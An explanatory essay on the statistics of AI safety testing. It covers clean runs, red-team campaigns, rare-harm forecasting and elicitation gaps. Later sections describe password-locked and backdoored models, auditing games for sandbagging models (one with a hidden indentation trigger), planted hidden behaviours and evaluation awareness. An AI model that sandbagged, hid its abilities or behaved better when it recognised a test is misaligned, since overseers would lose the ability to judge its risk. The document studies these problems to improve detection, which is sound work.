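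The meaning of a single harmful output also depends on the rival hypothesis. If the question is whether the model can ever produce the harm, one reproducible instance almost settles it, while a clean run is hardly any evidence because a capable model might produce the harm very rarely. But the table concerns how often the model produces it, and a single instance can then be reassuring. In 520 trials, we would expect about five harmful outputs at an elevated rate of 1 in 100, and two or three at half that rate. Seeing only one fits the lower rate much better, so it divides the odds of the elevated rate by about 7.

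Kaur states that above a certain harm rate (1 in 750 for 520 trials), a clean run is stronger evidence than one observed failure. The two support opposite conclusions, with the clean run stronger, only between that rate and about 1 in 375. At 1 in 500, for instance, a clean run divides the odds of the higher rate by 1.7 and a single failure multiplies them by 1.2. Above about 1 in 375, both favour the lower rate, and the clean run favours it more strongly.

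### Stopping early and testing for many harms

Testers can also use the same likelihood ratio to decide when to stop. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided test. The testers choose a threshold, such as a success rate of 1 in 100, and presume that the model meets or exceeds it until the results make that implausible. A small test therefore leaves them with "not shown to be safe", whereas a small drug trial tends to leave researchers with "no effect" because they start by presuming that the drug does nothing.

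Testers can allow for a success by running more trials. With a threshold of 1 in 100 and a 5 percent risk of error, they need 299 trials if the model never succeeds and 473 if it succeeds once. They must fix the number of trials in advance. If they discard every run of 299 that contains a success and start again, a model exactly at the threshold has a 40 percent chance of producing a clean run within ten attempts.

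Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential test, based on Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which lets testers look at the results as they come in. Suppose testers want to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 200, with a 5 percent risk of error either way. They start with a ratio of 1. Each clean trial multiplies it by 0.99/0.995, which lowers it by about half a percent, and each harmful output doubles it. They stop and accept the lower rate if the ratio falls to 1/19, or the higher rate if it rises to 19.

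If every trial is clean, they can stop after 585 trials. Each harmful output adds about 138 clean trials to that number. A test of fixed size with the same risks of error would need roughly 3,100 trials regardless of the results. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their procedure needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. But Wald's method depends on which alternative hypothesis is chosen. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted* (2025) examines a proposal to use the method for driver-assistance systems, and objects that the proposal derives its alternative hypothesis arbitrarily, even though this considerably affects how much testing is required.

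Developers usually test for many dangerous capabilities at once. If a model is exactly at the threshold for 20 of them, and each test has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one mistake is 64 percent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt one remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk among the tests. Each of the 20 tests is then allowed a 0.25 percent risk, and the clean run it needs at a threshold of 1 in 100 grows only from 299 trials to 597. When the two researchers applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

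### What counts as one trial

All these calculations need a count of independent trials, which testers can easily overstate. Suppose an expert spends a day trying to get a model to help with an attack. She sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the model's last reply, and fails. Kaur counts this as one trial, because the messages are neither independent nor alike. A second trial would need a fresh start, with a different expert or at least no memory of the first attempt. The upper bound is 3 percent if the team counts a hundred trials, but 95 percent if it counts one. Even five failed trials of this kind lower it only to 45 percent.

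That bound is on how often such a campaign would succeed. A campaign can still be far more informative than a long list of fixed prompts if it would usually succeed against a dangerous model and usually fail against an acceptable one. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign has a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, so it divides the odds of danger by 9. Fixed prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to do the same for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

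Now suppose that the detection rate is 0.9 but the false-alarm rate is 0.85, perhaps because the scoring rule counts any answer on a sensitive subject as harmful. One failed attack now divides the odds that the model is dangerous by only 1.5, and five divide them by 7.6, which is less than a single failure in the better campaign. If both rates were 0.9, any number of failures would leave the odds unchanged. Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. How informative a failed attack is depends on how well the procedure discriminates between dangerous and acceptable models, which a high success rate against dangerous models does not establish by itself.

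Kaur chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them. To measure the detection rate, testers need a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. The false-alarm rate may be harder to measure, because testers would need a model already known to be acceptable.

Fixed prompts are often less independent than they look, too. Test designers tend to write a few templates and produce many variants of each, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by the design effect,

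1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree, from 0 for no agreement beyond chance to 1 for complete agreement. If 520 prompts come in families of 10 and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the test is worth about 274 independent prompts. The rule of three then gives a bound of about 1.1 percent instead of 0.57. With families of 25 it is worth about 153, and the bound is about 2 percent. These are approximations, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the dependence directly.

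A developer's report may omit the data needed to make the correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, according to which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not include the number of harmful responses. A reader can calculate the rate per prompt, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent, but not the rate per response, which is what matters to someone using the model.

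The two rates can differ greatly because a model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its answers to the same question can vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. They first took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing its most probable next word, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each.

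| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would have found almost nothing wrong with Olmo-3-7B, and most of the problems it missed were rare. Repeating each request reveals rare answers, but it does not replace testing a variety of requests. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests, without trying to make them more effective, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about 1 in a million to 19 percent.

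### From the test to the public

A run of clean tests bounds the harm rate only for requests like those in the test. If a team tests a model with 520 English prompts and gets no harmful output, the results are equally compatible with a model that is harmless in every language and one that does harm whenever someone writes to it in Welsh. Testing more English prompts would not distinguish between the two. To draw a conclusion about deployment, the team needs a linking assumption about how the test requests relate to those the public will send.

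The simplest linking assumption is that some share of the public's requests matches the kinds tested, in the same proportions. Suppose that share is 99 percent. The 520 trials bound its harm rate at 0.57 percent, but the team knows nothing about the remaining 1 percent, all of which could lead to harm. The bound for all requests is therefore about 1.6 percent, and unlimited testing of the same kinds of request would lower it only to 1 percent.

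Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and another common test set, HarmBench, with that of 9,089 real requests from a public collection of conversations with AI models. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. This shows that the test sets do not represent ordinary use, but they were never meant to. They may be much closer to what attackers write, but Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

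Developers can make the linking assumption more plausible by testing on real requests. OpenAI does this with a method called deployment simulation, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). The developer takes conversations that users had with earlier models, removes identifying details, has the new model write the next response, and checks the responses for misbehaviour. The developer can then forecast the rate of each kind of misbehaviour before release and compare it with the actual rate afterwards. According to OpenAI's post on the method, forecasts in a study of GPT-5.4 got the direction of change right 92 percent of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

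Knowing the direction of a change is much less informative than knowing a rate, and replaying past conversations still assumes that future users will behave like past ones. The method is hardest to apply when a model uses tools, because the developer may have to reconstruct the files and systems the model was working on. The rule of three also applies, so if 100,000 replayed conversations are all clean, the harm rate could still be 3 in 100,000. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot repeat the exercise, because developers usually cannot share private conversations. Outsiders can start with public collections of conversations, but these do not represent all of a developer's traffic.

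Any linking assumption fails if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Even if the model does not do this, testers may want to draw a conclusion about many kinds of task from tests on a few. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when this is mathematically possible in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. They show that, for tests across several environments, the number of trials needed depends on a measure of how widely the environments are spread.

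### Rates too low to observe

If a model receives a million requests a day and each has a one in a million chance of leading to harm, it will do harm about once a day. By the rule of three, a team would need three million clean trials to show that the rate is no higher than one in a million. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rates that ordinary tests are too small to reveal.

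Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each request's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer to it will show the behaviour. This gives more information than a single answer, which shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. The probability can be above zero even for a request that has never produced a harmful answer. A few requests usually have much higher elicitation probabilities than the rest, and Jones and colleagues found that the highest ones rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows.

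In a hypothetical test, the worst request in 100 has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁶ chance. The exponent has fallen from 8 to 6, three quarters of its earlier value. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by three quarters again, giving 4.5 for the worst request in 10,000 and about 3.4 for the worst in 100,000, a chance of roughly 1 in 2,400. Jones and colleagues base this assumption on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. They fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

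The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent when 900 requests were used to forecast the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests.

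Even so, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same set of forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. So the method is usually roughly right, but the developer cannot tell in advance which forecasts will be very wrong.

Most of these experiments also measured the probability of one fixed piece of text, because this takes little computation, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers also gave good forecasts. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test, and they assumed that requests before and after release would come from the same distribution, though they note that real attackers may adapt to the model.

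Angell and colleagues later found a way to estimate elicitation probabilities from whole answers that takes less computation. They alter the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample answers from the copy. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. Angell and colleagues report that this technique, called importance sampling, can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95 percent of the time.

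These estimates were checked against 10,000 ordinary samples of each request, too few to measure the rarest harms. The comparison left out any request that produced no harmful answer in those samples, so nobody has verified the very lowest estimates, some of which are below 1 in a billion. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings and relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful. It was tested only on single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering. The estimates also gave good forecasts for requests outside the test, but there were only a little over twice as many of those as in the test.

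*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating the probability of a rare event in stages, without access to a model's internal workings. Suppose one random prompt in ten leads to a fairly bad response, one in ten of those prompts leads to a worse one, and one in ten of those leads to the worst kind. The worst kind then has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Each stage concentrates on prompts that passed the one before, so testers don't have to wait for a 1 in 1,000 event to happen by chance. With as few as 200 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long responses.

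They generated the prompts by a mathematical procedure, and they say the resulting probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the behaviour, as the length of a response does. The team testing for network break-ins could use it if they could score partial progress, such as finding an open port or guessing a password. If a model shows no sign of a behaviour before producing it in full, there are no stages to measure.

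## Whether the testers would have found the behaviour

The team whose model failed to break into a practice network would learn very little from repeating the test, even ten thousand times, if the model had no way to run programs. The team therefore needs to know the test's detection rate, which here is the probability that a model capable of breaking in would do so under the team's procedure.

An engineer can measure how often a test finds leaks by trying it on known leaks. AI testers have often assumed the equivalent rate for their own tests, or left it out, instead of measuring it. Their conclusions can then be badly wrong because of the elicitation gap, the difference between what a test brought out of a model and what a better effort would have brought out.

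### What makes a test more likely to succeed

Testers can begin by removing failures that have nothing to do with ability. METR (2024), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published guidelines for this. In the network test, a bug might cut off the end of the instructions, the model might refuse, or it might describe the attack and leave a human to carry it out. METR calls such failures "spurious" because a small fix removes them on almost any task. It advises testers to fix the problem and run the task again, or to count the run as a success.

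Other failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical idea, have no obvious remedy. METR advised testers to try to overcome these on a separate set of practice tasks and accept whatever failures remain in the final test. If testers adjusted the model on the final tasks, they could not tell whether it had improved generally or only on those tasks. METR called its advice "reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

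Better tools and scaffolding can make a much larger difference. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows, programming errors that let an attacker overwrite a computer's memory. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent when allowed several. Under the original procedure, a failure on one of these errors was almost as likely from this model as from one that could exploit none of them (a likelihood ratio of about 0.95), so the testers would have learned almost nothing from it.

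Testers also need enough expert time, and how much is enough depends on whom they are imitating. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* compares the labour and skill of a red team with those of the people who might misuse the model. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber and outperform lone terrorists, but they cannot match everyone who would experiment with the model if its weights (its numerical parameters) were public. Barnett and Thiergart add that a red team may be unable to match a state. Testers can gain an advantage by using a version without safety training, but they lose it if someone steals the weights.

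Testers with access to the weights can also fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples), read its internal activity while it works, or alter that activity to see what changes. If they had access to the training data, they could search it for examples of the fault. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that studies of how much a model helps people do harm should vary scaffolding, computing time, fine-tuning, and how much practice participants have had with the model.

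### How large the gap has been

METR (2024) measured some of these gains on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. GPT-4 completed 5 percent of them before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and 30 percent afterwards with the same simple scaffolding. METR then added more tools and had GPT-4 propose eight actions at each step. A second model, trained on human ratings, picked the best one. The rate rose to 38 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

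The gap was very large for a raw model and apparently modest for one that had learned to follow instructions and use tools. But METR spent only a day or two prompting the raw model, which may exaggerate the first gap. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and did not concentrate on dangerous tasks, so the second gap may be larger than it measured. METR also tried GPT-4 in two open-source agents, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own simplest agent. A tester who happened to pick one of those two would have underestimated GPT-4 without any sign that something was wrong.

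Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in a forum post on scaffolding, cite a much higher estimate from the same period. In a 2023 study by Davidson and co-authors, some improvements made after training helped as much as using 10 to 100 times more computing power in the original training.

More recent scaffolding has not always helped. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. It compared them by time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled human takes) that a model completes half the time. Claude Code gave Claude Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than METR's scaffold did in 50.7 percent of resamples of the results. Codex did so for GPT-5 in only 14.5 percent. Quadrupling the amount of text that Opus could process with Claude Code,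 to 32 million tokens (pieces of words), barely changed the result.

This comparison is also a null result, and it rules out only a large difference. Both commercial scaffolds were built for a person who checks on the work, and GPT-5 under Codex sometimes offered further help to a user who wasn't there. The researcher thought that small changes might improve the scaffolds moderately. The result is consistent with the buffer overflow results if scaffolding matters most when it supplies something the model lacked, and little when one adequate set-up replaces another. Testers cannot tell from a low score alone which situation they are in.

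### Planting a capability

To make a positive control, testers can hide a model's capability and see whether their procedure recovers it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model, and one seven-billion-parameter programming model wrote code as badly as a one-billion-parameter model. The researchers could therefore measure how much ability the training had hidden, then try to recover it without the password.

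Their main method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples of good answers. For tasks with long answers, such as programs or mathematical solutions, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries so little information. Training on examples from one subject often recovered hidden performance in others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

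Examples written by a mediocre model worked much less well. The locked models usually stopped well short of their real ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens conclusions from tests such as Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used examples written by an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise if a model could do something better than any human could demonstrate.

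Testers who have no good examples can try reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the task and the training rewards its successes. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at the subject, and so produced hardly any correct answers to reward. If a model never succeeds even by accident, a null result from reinforcement learning is therefore only weak evidence that it lacks the capability, though this is when testers are most tempted to conclude that it does.

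*The Elicitation Game* (2025), a later study by Felix Hofstätter and co-authors, compared three methods of recovering hidden capabilities: prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it writes. It tested them on password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains that circuit breaking trains the model's internal representations, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing. Researchers assume that this makes the capability harder to recover.

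Hofstätter and co-authors concluded in 2025 that steering failed. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a steering method it presents overturns this conclusion for multiple-choice reasoning and narrows it for programming. If this is right, the earlier failure was due to the steering methods of the time. A measured detection rate applies only to the version of the method that was tested, so it has to be measured again for each new version.

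### Planting a fault for someone else to find

In those experiments, the researchers knew what each model was hiding. Real testers don't have this knowledge, and they can also wrongly flag honest models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested detection under these conditions in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, using two teams from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team built five models, two of which hid some of their ability. The other team had to work out which models were hiding ability, without knowing how many were.

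The builders made the behaviour hard to find. One dishonest model, Cedar, imitated a smaller model on many tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation. The builders also gave two of the honest models odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, to arouse suspicion.

The auditors first spent 160 person-hours testing the five models without being allowed to train them, and classified one correctly. They suspected Oak, but cleared Cedar and suspected all three honest models. One of the honest models was a small model the auditors had been told they could trust, copied and padded with layers that did nothing. The auditors then had another 80 hours, in which they could fine-tune the models. They caught Cedar and became less suspicious of one honest model, but also less sure about Oak, so they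 ended with two of the five correct.

The auditors caught one of the two dishonest models in each phase, but their clean verdicts were no evidence of honesty. In the first phase, the only model they cleared was dishonest. In the second, they cleared one of the two dishonest models and one of the three honest ones, so a clean verdict had a likelihood ratio of (1/2)/(1/3), or 1.5, in favour of dishonesty. Taken at face value, a clean verdict should have made people slightly more suspicious. But five models are far too few to take that ratio at face value, as Taylor and colleagues say, and the rules may have encouraged the auditors to exaggerate their suspicions.

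Small experiments leave the detection rate very uncertain. If testers find the fault in one of two planted models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 to 99 percent. To rule out a rate below 90 percent at the usual 5 percent level, they would have to find it in 29 planted models out of 29. The calculation is the same as for a clean run.

Testers did better in an earlier game, reported in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Samuel Marks and co-authors, 2025). The researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim related to reward hacking, which means earning high marks in training without doing what the developers wanted. Three of four teams discovered the aim. Because all four examined the same model, the result indicates how much teams differ in finding this one fault, but it is only weak evidence of how often they would find others.

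### An audit repeated hundreds of times

Human auditors are expensive, and they cannot repeat a test once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead and tested many more hidden behaviours. They planted 14 behaviours in separate versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess to it, which produced 56 models.

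The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could question each model and sometimes had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the audit 16 times for each model and tool.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It removed the usual chat format and let the model continue a piece of text, with a second AI model supplying varied openings. Without the second model, the same technique did no better than conversation, mainly because the agent rarely used it. In two thirds of the runs that offered it, the agent never tried it.

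Access to the models' internal activity helped less than might be expected. On the easiest models, it raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but the best tools that relied only on prompting did better. One tool that used this access, meant to steer a model towards honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3 percent. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions. More access can therefore lower the detection rate if testers don't know how to use it.

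The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. It succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs, averaged over the tools, when they had trained the model on documents describing its behaviour and used the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in only 22.2 percent when they had trained the model on examples of the behaviour and used the stronger training.

### From a success rate to a likelihood ratio

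Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model secretly favours one country's interests. The developer runs an audit like these, and none of the ten guesses mentions this bias. If the audit never reports the bias in a model that lacks it, the likelihood ratio of the null result is 1 minus the detection rate. The table uses the measured detection rates, on the assumption that the developer's model resembles the models with planted behaviours.

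| Audit | Detection rate | Likelihood ratio of a null result | Probability of the bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only, all models | 35.5% | 0.65 | 13.9% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 0.42 | 9.5% |
| Best tool, easiest models | 86.6% | 0.13 | 3.2% |
| Average over tools, hardest models | 22.2% | 0.78 | 16.3% |

If the best tool finds nothing, the probability that the behaviour is present roughly halves. This is useful evidence, but it would not satisfy Kaur's regulator, who needs a likelihood ratio of 1/100. False alarms would weaken it further. An agent with ten guesses will sometimes name a behaviour that isn't there, and if it did so for one in ten models without the behaviour, the ratio for the best tool would rise from 0.42 to 0.47.

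Repeating the audit might not get the developer to 1/100, because the agent finds some behaviours much more often than others. Six failures would be enough if the runs were independent, since 0.42^6 is about 0.005. In ordinary conversation, however, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. In one version of a model that was biased against regulating AI, it found the bias in 1 run of 16.

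Suppose half of all hidden behaviours are easy to find, with a detection rate of 95 percent, and half are hard, with a rate of 21 percent. The average is still 58 percent. But after one or two failed runs, almost all the remaining probability is that the behaviour is a hard one, so the developer would need 17 failures to reach 1/100 instead of six. If the agent found the same 58 percent of behaviours every time and never found the rest, repeating the audit after the first run would provide no more evidence.

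Changing the tool would then be better. Conversation revealed the bias against regulation in only one of 16 runs, but the bias appeared in 15 of 16 when a second model supplied varied opening words for the answers. Another tool, which made the model write the user's side of the conversation, exposed a habit of giving only praise to Anthropic's researchers. The model invented users who claimed to work for Anthropic, a trace of its training data, and the agent investigated further.

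### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

All these likelihood ratios depend on the planted fault being about as hard to find as a real one, and there are good reasons to think it may be easier. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a fault that arises gradually in ordinary training may be spread more widely. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a password lock is a simple rule, and that they had just trained the hidden skill into the model, so the skill was probably easier to elicit than a natural one would be.

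They tested this suspicion with tiny models on a toy task, training some with the lock from the start and fine-tuning others to add it later. The first group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. That was still a small number, but a test with a fixed number of examples could succeed on one kind of model and fail on the other.

Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. In Taylor and colleagues' study, the builders trained Cedar and Oak directly to conceal their ability, as a dishonest developer might. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might leave evidence in its written reasoning, but there was none to find in these two. The measured detection rate also depended heavily on how hard the builders tried. In a practice game against simpler models that the builders had made little effort to disguise, the same auditors identified one of the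 two dishonest models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest ones.

Nobody knows which planted models are the best guide to natural faults, so it makes sense to use many kinds and report the range. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) uses 48 planted models, built from three base models with four types of lock. In AuditBench, detection rates ranged from 22 percent on the hardest models to 87 percent with the best tool on the easiest. A developer who quoted only the higher figure would present a null result as about six times stronger evidence than one who quoted only the lower.

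A failed positive control is often easier to interpret than a successful one. Testers who miss a crude planted fault have no grounds for drawing conclusions from their failure to find a subtle one. Finding the planted fault shows only that they can find faults of that kind.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish a lower limit on what a model can do but never an upper one, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited everything. Grey and Segerie (2025) similarly say in *Safety by Measurement* that tests can confirm a capability but cannot definitively prove its absence. They are right about proof, but if a test recovers a capability from nearly every comparable model in which it was planted, finding nothing is evidence of absence, at least for the methods and resources that the testers used. A better method could later undercut that conclusion, so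 Redwood Research recommends repeating the tests as scaffolding and training improve.

### Whether training reveals a capability or teaches it

Fine-tuning can also cause the opposite error. If the team trains its model on records of successful break-ins and the model then breaks into the practice network, it may have been hiding the skill or may have learned it from those records. In an extreme case from Redwood Research, testers want to know whether a model would misbehave only when it sees the date 2024, so they train it to do so. The model succeeds, but GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, probably would too, because the rule is so easy to learn.

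Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if a reasonable prompt could bring it out. A model that translates French when asked to act as a professional translator has the ability, but if it can translate only with a French dictionary in the prompt, the prompt has supplied the ability. Training examples can also supply an ability, and it is harder to tell how much they have supplied.

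In the auditing game, training on a single correct example recovered everything that Cedar was hiding. But the same training also raised one honest model's score by 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and the trusted comparison model's score by 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. It brought most models close to a perfect score at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same moves and the model could repeat the game in the example.

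After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one example of the hacking exercises, and its score rose by about 35 points. The right password raised the score by only 13. Training therefore exposed the hidden ability but also added to it, or brought out something that the password did not. An auditor who assumed that Oak had been hiding all 35 points would have overestimated the hidden amount nearly threefold.

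Testers can reduce this error by giving an honest model the same training and comparing the improvements, as the auditors did with their trusted model. They can also use very few examples, which gives the model less to learn from. Training on different tasks from those in the test avoids teaching the answers, but a model that hides only one skill may go on hiding it. For example, training Oak on tasks where it was already doing its best did not unlock its performance on the hacking exercises. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise found that examples from subjects the lock didn't cover did little to remove it.

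The type of training doesn't show whether it brought out a latent ability or added a new one. As *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues, imitating very good examples can give a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning under tight constraints may only make existing behaviour more frequent. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal measure intended to distinguish the two.

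The possibility that training teaches a model the skill being tested weakens a positive result much more than a null one. A model that still cannot break into the network after good training probably could not do so before it. Suppose a test based on prompting has a detection rate of 50 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, while one based on training has rates of 95 and 30 percent because it sometimes teaches the skill. A success multiplies the odds of a hidden capability by 10 in the prompting test, but only by about 3 in the training test. A failure divides the odds by 1.9 in the prompting test and by 14 in the training test.

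Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in this field a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, which favours using the training test to clear a model. If a model shows no dangerous skill when prompted but does after training, the developer has to ask who else could train it. If the public can reach the model only through a service that doesn't allow fine-tuning, a skill it learned during the test may pose no danger. If the developer plans to publish the weights, or cannot prevent their theft, an attacker could train the model the same way, and it hardly matters whether it had the skill beforehand.

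## Models that recognise a test or hide what they can do

A gas main leaks in the same way whether or not an engineer is testing it, but restaurant cooks may know when an inspector is coming and clean the kitchen that morning. A spotless kitchen would then be weak evidence of how clean it is the rest of the year, and more visits would not help if the cooks had warning of every one.

A model can look safer in a test than it is in two ways. In a test of capability, it may sandbag, or deliberately underperform. In a test of propensity, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Both usually depend on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Awareness can also make results look too bad. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has worked out that nothing real is at stake.

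### A floor that more tests cannot lower

Let *p* be the probability, before any testing, that a model is dangerous. Let *h* be the probability that a dangerous model would hide from every test. If it doesn't hide, each test catches it with probability *d*. A dangerous model then passes *n* independent tests with probability

*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*)ⁿ

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks to nothing and the first stays where it is. If a safe model always passes, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of danger after an endless run of clean tests:

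*ph* / (*ph* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose *p* is 0.2 and both *h* and *d* are 0.5. One clean test lowers the probability of danger from 20 to 15.8 percent, five lower it to 11.4 percent, and ten lower it to 11.1 percent. Further clean tests leave it at 11.1 percent. If dangerous models never hid, five clean tests would lower it to 0.8 percent.

Expressed as odds, the floor is the prior odds multiplied by *h*, so the likelihood ratio of a clean run can never fall below *h*. Kaur's regulator needs a ratio of 1/100, which no number of such tests can provide unless *h* is below 1 percent. With *p* still at 0.2, the floor as a probability is 2.4 percent if *h* is 0.1 and 18.4 percent if *h* is 0.9.

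After ten clean tests, nearly all the remaining probability of danger comes from the possibility that the model is hiding what it can do, so an eleventh test of the same kind is a waste of effort. The clean run has still lowered the probability of danger, and taking it as a sign of danger would repeat Earl Warren's mistake about sabotage. The exception is a record cleaner than a safe model would usually manage. If a safe model fails one test in 100 by accident and a hiding model never fails, the safe model passes 100 tests in a row only 37 percent of the time, so a clean run of 100 would raise the probability of danger from 20 to about 25 percent.

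Nobody has measured *h*. It depends on whether a dangerous model could recognise tests and on whether it would act on that consistently.

### Whether models can recognise a test

In 2025, Needham and co-authors made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. As Li and colleagues describe it, they asked nine leading models which of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from tests and which from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which a model takes many steps using tools. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) adds that even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

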